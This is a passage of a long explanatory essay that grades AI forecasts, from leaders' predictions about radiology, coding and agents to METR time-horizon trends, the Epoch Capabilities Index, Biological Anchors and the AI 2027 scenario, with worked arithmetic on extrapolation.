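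Sceptics can make claims specific enough to test. In 2022 Marcus publicly offered Musk a bet on AGI. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts raised the pool to 500,000 dollars. The writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, agreed that passing the proposed tests would be real progress. Musk had not replied when Marcus and Wadhwa published their account.

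## Predictions by company leaders and famous researchers

Unlike most sceptics, company leaders and famous researchers often give dates, so a reader can tell when to check their forecasts. But they may say what AI will do without saying for whom or how well, and whether the forecast counts as correct then depends on how generously the reader interprets it.

### Hinton on radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then said, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," which The New Republic includes but many later quotations omit. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction (AI will do the diagnostic work) from the advice (stop training people). Hinton was an expert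 on what neural networks could do, but not on how hospitals use radiologists.

The prediction had not come true by 2021. By 2026 it was partly right, because AI had overtaken radiologists on some narrow tasks. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports that a Mayo Clinic model spotted 73% of pancreatic cancers in scans taken long before diagnosis, while radiologists spotted 38.9%. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a study of 3,856 brain scans in which software found 84.6% of aneurysms and radiologists found 71.8%, though more of the software's alerts were false alarms.

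AI does worse when it has to read any scan that comes in. On the 50 difficult cases of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists got 83% right and the best general-purpose model, GPT-5, got 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that a newer model soon reached 57%. Specialised models came closer to radiologists. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's paper, cites an independent trial in which reviewers rated 65.4% of an earlier version's reports clinically acceptable, against 79.6% of radiologists' reports. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), radiologists were still more accurate on a balanced set of chest X-rays than every system tested. On capability, Hinton was therefore wrong only about timing, and at this pace the remaining gap may close soon.

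Hinton's advice was much worse than his prediction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of American radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Specialist training often takes five or six years, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice would have run out of new radiologists around 2022, in the middle of a shortage.

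Hinton explained the mistake in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said that when scans become cheaper to read, hospitals do more of them. If AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 20%, a 25% rise in the number of scans would keep radiologists just as busy, because $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. Hinton had also based his idea of the profession on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only read scans. Diagnosis takes up about a third of a typical radiologist's time, according to an analysis by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes.

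In the same interview, Hinton recalled predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". This is a stronger claim than the one he made in 2016, because software can outperform people at a task for years before anyone lets it work alone.

### Whose code, which agents, smarter than whom

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as false "in the relevant sense", but the verdict depends on whose code he meant. The prediction was far off for code in general, since AI Prophecy Index, a public ledger of forecasts, puts AI's share of production code at 27% to 41% in 2026. It was much closer for Anthropic's own code. AI was writing most of that by January 2026, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*, although "most" could be well short of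 90%. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that the claim "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" after the deadline passed.

The measure also matters, because AI can produce thousands of lines of routine code in minutes. It could therefore write 90% of all lines while people still did most of the difficult work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, worded a similar forecast more carefully. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's own AI projects, not counting autocomplete, but only Meta can check that. Amodei's claim concerns what programmers do at work, although it sounds like a claim about capability. His error was mainly about adoption outside his own company.

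Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 blog post that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change companies' output. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself.) AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The first half of the prediction could hardly fail, because "may" and "first" mean that one useful agent at one firm would be enough. The half about output is a real test, and most agents weren't good enough to pass it. Altman was wrong about how broad the new capability would be. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that models trained to reason became much better at mathematics and coding in 2025, but that this did not enable them to book a flight or organise an event.

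Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". This was arguably already true if "smarter" means knowing more facts, but it was false at the end of 2025 if it means better than the best person at everything. In 2025 he said more clearly that superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". One skill at which some person still beats every AI system is enough to refute that, and in June 2026 reading chest X-rays was such a skill. With less than a month of 2026 left, this forecast will almost certainly fail too, and the error is again about what AI can do and by when.

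### Two predictions that came true

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected AI "to be capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026, and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The forecast for 2026 was clearly correct. Todd notes that by October of that year, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. That is significant by any ordinary standard, so OpenAI's date of 2028 for significant discoveries was more than a year too late. The forecast was only about capability, so it could come true without hospitals or employers changing how they work.

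The other correct prediction came from Amodei, who said in August 2023 that in two or three years a model could seem "basically like a generally well-educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour. Chatbots had met that standard by August 2026. Marcus, in *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, treats the statement as a prediction of AGI, which is a much higher bar, and accuses Amodei of quietly moving the date back. In 2025 Amodei gave another two to three years for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that the two statements describe different things and so can have different dates. Going by the wording, the commenter is right, though "could" and "basically" also made the first forecast fairly safe.

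### What leaders know and what they gain

Company leaders see AI systems before the public does. This should help them most in forecasting capability over the next year or so, and very little in forecasting how customers will respond. This fits Sam Altman's assessment in May 2026 that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", quoted in Thubron's *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. By August he was blaming the economy's "inertia", according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*.

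Outsiders can rarely check what leaders know. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Even Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder with full access, was unsure of the figure. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

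Leaders also gain attention, investment and influence with legislators when people believe their predicted dates, and Marcus suggests that Amodei's predictions may serve to raise Anthropic's valuation. On jobs, the same interests can favour a milder forecast. In 2025 Altman warned that whole categories of jobs could vanish, and Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* points out that both softened these warnings in 2026 while their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. The evidence had also changed, since the Yale Budget Lab had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the two men, so a ministry that cares about jobs should follow the employment figures directly.

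### When "six months" means six to 18

Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, offers a correction. Anyone who assumed that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 would, he writes, "have done pretty well". There are two ways to extend this to other periods. If a leader announces a wait of $d$ months, the actual wait $w$ might be up to a year longer, or up to three times as long:

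$$d \le w \le d + 12 \qquad \text{or} \qquad d \le w \le 3d$$

The two versions are identical for a six-month forecast but differ widely for longer ones. The table applies both versions to the latest date in each prediction. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 Musk gave the end of 2025 as the date, so the table counts his forecast from late 2024.

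| Prediction | Stated date | Up to a year late | Up to three times the wait | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: better than radiologists | 2021 | 2022 | 2031 | True of some narrow tasks |
| Amodei, 2023: an hour of educated conversation | August 2026 | August 2027 | 2032 | True |
| Musk, 2024: smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Not on a strict reading |
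| Altman, 2025: agents change companies' output | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Clearest in programming |
| Amodei, 2025: 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026 | Probably not, for all code |
| OpenAI, 2025: more significant discoveries | 2028 or later | 2029 or later | Early 2030s or later | True by October 2026 |

Amodei's forecast about code is the fairest test because it is the only one with a wait of about six months. The correction works reasonably well for code at Anthropic. It appears to fail for code overall, because AI's share would have had to rise from at most 41% to 90% within months. Many organisations would first have had to change how they worked, and leaders cannot tell how long that will take from what they see in the laboratory.

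For Hinton's forecast, adding a year is far too little, while tripling the wait gives a range of 2021 to 2031, which is too wide to help a medical school decide how many people to train. The rule fails in the opposite direction for OpenAI's forecast, because neither version allows for an event that comes early. Musk keeps renewing his forecast, so anyone who applies the correction to his latest statement will always expect the event soon. The count should instead start from the first time he made the claim.

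Todd's correction also comes from 18 months in which progress was faster than almost everyone expected, so it may not suit a slower period. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) finds that executives' predictions are two to three years too early. But it appeared in March 2026, when a prediction for the end of 2025 could be at most three months overdue, so that figure is a guess for recent predictions. Averaging the delays only of predictions that have come true has the opposite problem, because it makes leaders' timing look more accurate than it is.

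In January 2026 Amodei said that AI would replace most of software engineers' work within six to 12 months, a prediction that is now being tested. Adding up to a year to that forecast makes the latest date January 2028, and tripling the 12-month wait makes it January 2029.

### Why public ledgers disagree

Several websites now track AI predictions, and the hit rates they report depend heavily on which predictions they include. AI Forecast Ledger, which records "the loudest public predictions", had settled five by 4 September 2026 and counted one as a hit, a rate of 20%. The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's about intelligence and Altman's about agents. The hit was Yudkowsky's prediction about the Mathematical Olympiad, though he is not a company leader and had only committed to a probability of at least 16%. Adding OpenAI's prediction about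 small discoveries and Amodei's 2023 forecast would raise the rate to three in seven, or 43%. Five cases are also too few to estimate a hit rate, since one hit in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

A forecaster's score also depends on the grading rules. AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton on whether demand for radiologists or their number fell, which tests his advice but not his claim about AI capability. AI Prophecy Index, which covers 56 predictions by three forecasters and uses AI to help grade them, can be very generous. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that big technology companies would earn 100 billion dollars a year from AI by mid-2026, and the site marks this as confirmed by adding up the companies' entire cloud revenue, including services unrelated to AI. Boys Who Cried AI appears, from its name and entries, to collect only failed predictions, so its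 hit rate would be zero however accurate forecasters were.

Suppose that a share $h$ of all predictions come true, and that a ledger includes each hit with probability $a$ and each miss with probability $b$. Its expected hit rate is then roughly

$$\hat h = \frac{a h}{a h + b(1-h)}$$

If 60% of predictions come true but misses are five times as likely as hits to be listed, 23% of the predictions on the list will have come true. If hits are five times as likely to be listed, the figure will be 88%. The list can also change after publication. AI Forecast Ledger had 12 forecasts on 15 August 2026 and 11 three weeks later.

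## Extending measured trends

Outsiders can check a forecast that extends a measured trend, unlike one based on what a company leader has seen, because it uses published measurements and they can redo it with different choices. The analyst chooses a series and a scale, fits a line, extends it, and puts an interval around the result. Individual forecasters often do worse than this procedure. In the AI Digest survey, their largest miss was on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, where the best score rose from 35% to 82% and the median forecast was 62%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents argued from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing scores.

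### From a series to a forecast

The series should measure the same thing in the same way for several years. Analysts usually keep only the models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out, because planners mostly want to know what the best available system can do.

The scale should turn steady progress into a roughly straight line. If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. A percentage can't keep rising like that because it stops at 100%, so analysts convert a score $s$ to log-odds:

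$$\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to about 18%, or from 96% to 98%. Todd says some of his forecasts were too slow because he treated gains at very low scores as small.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Whether progress is "speeding up" therefore depends partly on the scale. A planner learns more by asking what score the trend line gives for a particular date, and how much that score changes on another reasonable scale.

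Fitting means finding the line $y = a + bt$ that passes closest to the points. To extend it, the analyst puts in a later date and converts the answer back to hours or percent. If $n$ models scatter around the line with standard deviation $s$, an interval for a new model at date $t$ is

$$a + bt \;\pm\; k\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average date in the series and $k$ is about 1.8 for a 90% interval with 13 models. The last term makes the interval wider the further the line extends. But the formula takes for granted that the line will continue, so the planner has to add the chance of a break separately.

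A curve may also suit the data better than a line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, the researchers fitted each shape to only the early data, measured how far it missed the later data, and repeated this with more and more of the series. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines forecast best, with one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't settle how fast growth will be in the long run.

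### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks stop being useful after a few years because models come to solve nearly everything in them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a measure that tries to avoid this by expressing difficulty as human working time, which has no upper limit. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

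METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has only an estimate. An AI system attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

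$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (h/H_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the length of the task, $H_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 0.8. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so a time horizon quoted without its success rate can be misleading by a factor of five.

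The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the system usually finishes them several times faster. The horizon doesn't cover everything a professional does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained pieces of technical work that a computer can mark, and the people who set the times start without background knowledge of the task, like a new hire. Success is uneven even near the horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

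By the spring of 2026 the longest measured horizons were several times higher. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records, and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warned at the time that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was about 4.3 months. Part of the difference came from the new tasks, which METR (2026) reports lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, making the trend steeper. In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes far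 longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by nearly five months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because their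 times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An analyst who fits a trend mainly to models with time horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range should expect slower doubling beyond it. But time horizons kept doubling beyond 30 minutes without slowing, so underlying ability was probably growing faster than before.

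### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many models on many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI uses these results to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if it was never tested on easy ones. As Globaia explains, Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and refits everything when new results arrive, so old scores can shift by a few points. Anyone who bets on the index should write down which version counts.

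The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Individual scores are uncertain by about three points either way, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress at the current rate.

The index and the time horizon agree well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the index implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which matches METR's figure. The match is only limited confirmation, because the rule comes from models in METR's own sample. Naam also argues that horizons are far shorter on real work inside AI companies.

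Epoch AI last fitted its trend line to models released up to June 2026. Extended to 12 November, the line gives a score of 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 174, which is six points above the line and right at the top of the interval. The line does not reach 174 until April 2027. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places OpenAI's newest model beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, though neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

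### First example: the time horizon at the end of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. When one of its surveys opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours, and the panel had to forecast the best value by the end of the year. The wait is 255 days, or 8.4 months. With a doubling time of $D$ months, the trend gives

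$$H = 1.5 \times 2^{8.4/D}$$

which is 3.4 hours for the old doubling time of seven months and 6.4 hours for four months. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. All three are close to the seven-month line, whether or not anyone calculated it.

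Yet the faster pace was already visible. The time horizon had risen from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 1.5 hours by April. That is 1.85 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every four and a half months, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. Todd's forecast of about 6 hours was close to the four-month trend line.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. This more than doubled the record in 18 days, a faster rise than the actual improvement in AI over that time. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and doesn't test some models at all, so the 1.5-hour record was already out of date when the panel used it as a starting point. The table repeats the calculation from the new value.

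| Starting point (author's arithmetic) | Year end, doubling every 7 months | Year end, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |

One new measurement raised the forecast about as much as switching from the slow doubling time to the fast one, so an outdated starting value can make a forecast too low. Always starting from the latest record is also a mistake, because a model that happens to be far above the line would raise all later forecasts. Fitting the line to the whole series, with each model at its release date, protects against both errors.

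A rough check suggests that the highest figure in the table was the best one. If GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes corresponds to 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the horizon doubles every five points, a model at 174 points should have an 80% horizon of nearly 12 hours. An error of three points in the index would change that estimate by a factor of 1.5, and the estimate applies a rule of thumb well beyond the models it came from.

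### Second example: FrontierMath in September 2026

The best score on FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, went from 2% to 40.7% over 2025. Suppose that a planner had extended this by nine months at the start of 2026. A straight line in percentage points adds three-quarters of 38.7 points and arrives at about 70%. In log-odds, 2% is −3.89 and 40.7% is −0.38, so the year's gain was 3.52, and

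$$-0.38 + 0.75 \times 3.52 = 2.26$$

which converts back to about 91%.

But OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score from 2% to 24% in early results before 2025 began. Starting from 24% reduces the year's gain in log-odds to 0.78 and the forecast to about 55%.

| Score at the start of 2025 (author's arithmetic) | September 2026, line in points | September 2026, line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
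| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, counting o3 | 53% | 55% |

By September 2026 the best score was 94%, Todd reports. The log-odds line from 2% came very close, and the one from the more recent baseline was 39 points too low. The older baseline did better by coincidence, so its accuracy isn't a reason to use old baselines. It left out the result for o3, an early sign of what reasoning models could do, and so counted a jump from late 2024 as progress in 2025. This made 2025 look as fast as 2026 turned out to be. Progress in log-odds was about 1.2 times as fast in 2026 as in 2025 if measured from 2%, and more than five times as fast if measured from 24%. Two points aren't enough to tell which description is right, and a planner with only two should treat the whole range from 55% to 91% as plausible.

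The comparison is valid only if all the scores cover the same problems. FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI treats Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as separate sets. Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is 40%, which matches Epoch AI's 40.7%, and he gives the 94% as the next point in the same series. The scores are therefore probably comparable, but he doesn't name the tiers. If the later test left out harder problems that the earlier one included, the change of test would explain some of the rise.

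### Ceilings and training toward the test

A log-odds line assumes that the highest possible score is 100%. If the real ceiling is $c$, the better scale for a score $s$ is $\ln\frac{s}{c-s}$. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, between 5% and 10% of the problems are probably faulty, and all the models Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best model scored 80.9%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, some respondents forecast average scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82.

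A benchmark near its ceiling is no longer useful for forecasting. Once the best score on FrontierMath is 94%, a model somewhat better than today's and one vastly better would both score close to 100%. Analysts who want to extend the trend have to move to harder problems, which starts a new series with only a few data points.

Companies also choose which scores to improve. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some laboratories employ people to raise the score. An analyst can still extend such a series, sometimes very accurately, but the score is then a weaker guide to performance on tasks that nobody trained for. Epoch AI found a hint of this when it compared progress on four measures. The three on which progress had sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by trial and reward.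 Epoch found no speedup on the fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

METR's November update also covers work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. A planner who needs a forecast of AI's research judgement shouldn't use the doubling time measured on programming tasks.

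### Breaks in the trend

In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous months would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they turned out too low. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2024. Two years at the old rate would have taken the record to about 155, and two years at the new rate to about 171. A halfway forecast of 163 would have missed by about 8 points whichever trend continued. It is safer to consider both trends, give each a probability, and use a forecast interval that covers both.

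The estimated slope depends on where the analyst puts the break. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. These differences matter little over one year, since a rise of 16.4 points instead of 14 puts AI about two months further ahead each year.

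A bigger change may have begun in late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the comparison period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR pointed out that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The public data alone don't settle whether the rate of progress has changed. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate before and after, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

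Whether the trend jumped once or became steeper makes a large difference to a planner. If the record of 174 was high by chance, the old trend still holds and gives about 184 at the end of 2027. If AI jumped by six points and then continued at the old rate, the figure is 190. If the whole field now moves 1.9 times as fast, the figure is about 204, which by the rule of thumb means an 80% time horizon seven times as long as in the second case. By the middle of 2027, the second and third cases should be about seven points apart, so a few new models should be enough to start distinguishing them.

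### Tasks too long to measure

Forecaster Ajeya Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes how one of her trend forecasts became outdated within weeks. On 14 January 2026, when the record 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

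The 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so AI could have hardly improved since the previous record or already passed her forecast for December. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that month that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. Only 19 tasks in the revised set were longer, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. With so few failures left to count, small decisions in the analysis affect the estimate more. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while older models' values changed less.

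Adding longer tasks, as METR did in November, helps only up to a point, because a project that would take one person a year is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. An hour spent fixing a single fault in a program is hard to divide, since the person has to keep the whole problem in mind. Cotra suggests that systems able to do 80-hour tasks reliably might keep making progress on software projects of almost any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces, though she doubts this would fully work. If it did, the measured horizon could jump from weeks to years with little change in what any one system can do. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team of people would take, since extra people shorten a year-long project but not a one-hour repair.

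## Forecasts from models and scenarios

Unlike a trend line, which shows only how fast AI has been improving, a model can predict a change of pace because it specifies what drives progress and how strongly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model METR's time horizon (the length of task that an AI system can complete) as depending on computing power and on better algorithms. Investment in computing power also leads to better algorithms in their model. Because the horizon and computing power have both grown at constant rates since 2019, they conclude that the growth rates must be proportional. If computing power grew at half its usual rate, a horizon doubling time of 4.3 months would become 8.6 months. Under OpenAI's projection of its computing power, the model's date for a one-month horizon at 80% success is seven years later than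 the trend line's.

One model assumes that AI systems cannot improve AI software faster and faster without extra computing power. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, builds models that allow this acceleration, which can make the same trend line curve upwards. Both kinds of model fit past data, so the forecast date depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions.

### Biological Anchors

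Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, was the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody would have that much. For the requirement, she took a weighted average of several guesses, most famously one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. For the supply, she projected spending on AI, the price of computation, and progress in algorithms, which lets the same hardware achieve more. Together these give "effective compute". If it starts at $C_0$ and grows by a factor $g$ each year, it reaches the requirement $R$ after

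$$t = \frac{\log(R/C_0)}{\log g}$$

years. The largest model of the time, GPT-3, had taken about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train, and Cotra's central date fell in the 2050s.

That date now looks about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten. Yet most of the premises held. Progress did come from huge data centres, and Cotra was close on both spending and prices. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. The retrospective takes its data from a review by John Crox, in which computing power grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved 3-fold, for a combined 10.7-fold increase a year.

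To see what such an error costs, suppose that the requirement is $10^{35}$ operations, a trillion times GPT-3's training.

| Yearly growth in computing power (illustrative arithmetic) | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as measured | 18 years | 12 years |
| 2-fold | 29 years | 15 years |

The mistake about algorithms shifts the forecast by six years if computing power grows quickly and by 14 if it grows slowly, so an error in one input can increase the effect of an error in another. Cotra's smaller errors, such as ignoring that training runs were getting longer, all shifted the forecast in the same direction.

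Cotra's 30% came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered the figure because she expected slower progress on a much broader task. Later research found that the measured pace can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she did "very little research" on this input. Astral Codex Ten also credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with pointing out that a complicated-looking model can depend on one or two parameters.

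The model's structure held up better than its forecast date. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when recent growth rates are used as inputs. A planner who kept the formula and updated its inputs every year would have been much better prepared than one who remembered only "the 2050s".

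### AI 2027 and why a scenario is not a median

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a fictional scenario with numerical estimates. In it, a company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research. Its systems take over the company's coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year.

The median date of *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and other members of the team had later medians, though many readers took the title as the team's central estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five plausible futures are slower. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the co-author Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but working out the details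 produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even if a particular one is unlikely.

The most likely year can also be much earlier than the median. Progress can't arrive before today but might take many decades, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster's waiting time followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such quantities, with a median of four years and a spread of $\sigma = 0.8$. The single most likely date is then

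$$4 \times e^{-0.8^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

away, in the middle of 2027, while the median is in 2029 and the mean in late 2030. The chance of arrival by the most likely date is only 21%. A forecaster can therefore call 2027 the likeliest year and still think it will probably take longer.

### Grading the scenario

Because *AI 2027* is so specific, its authors could check it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measure progress with a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For a quantity that has reached the level $x$, one can calculate it as

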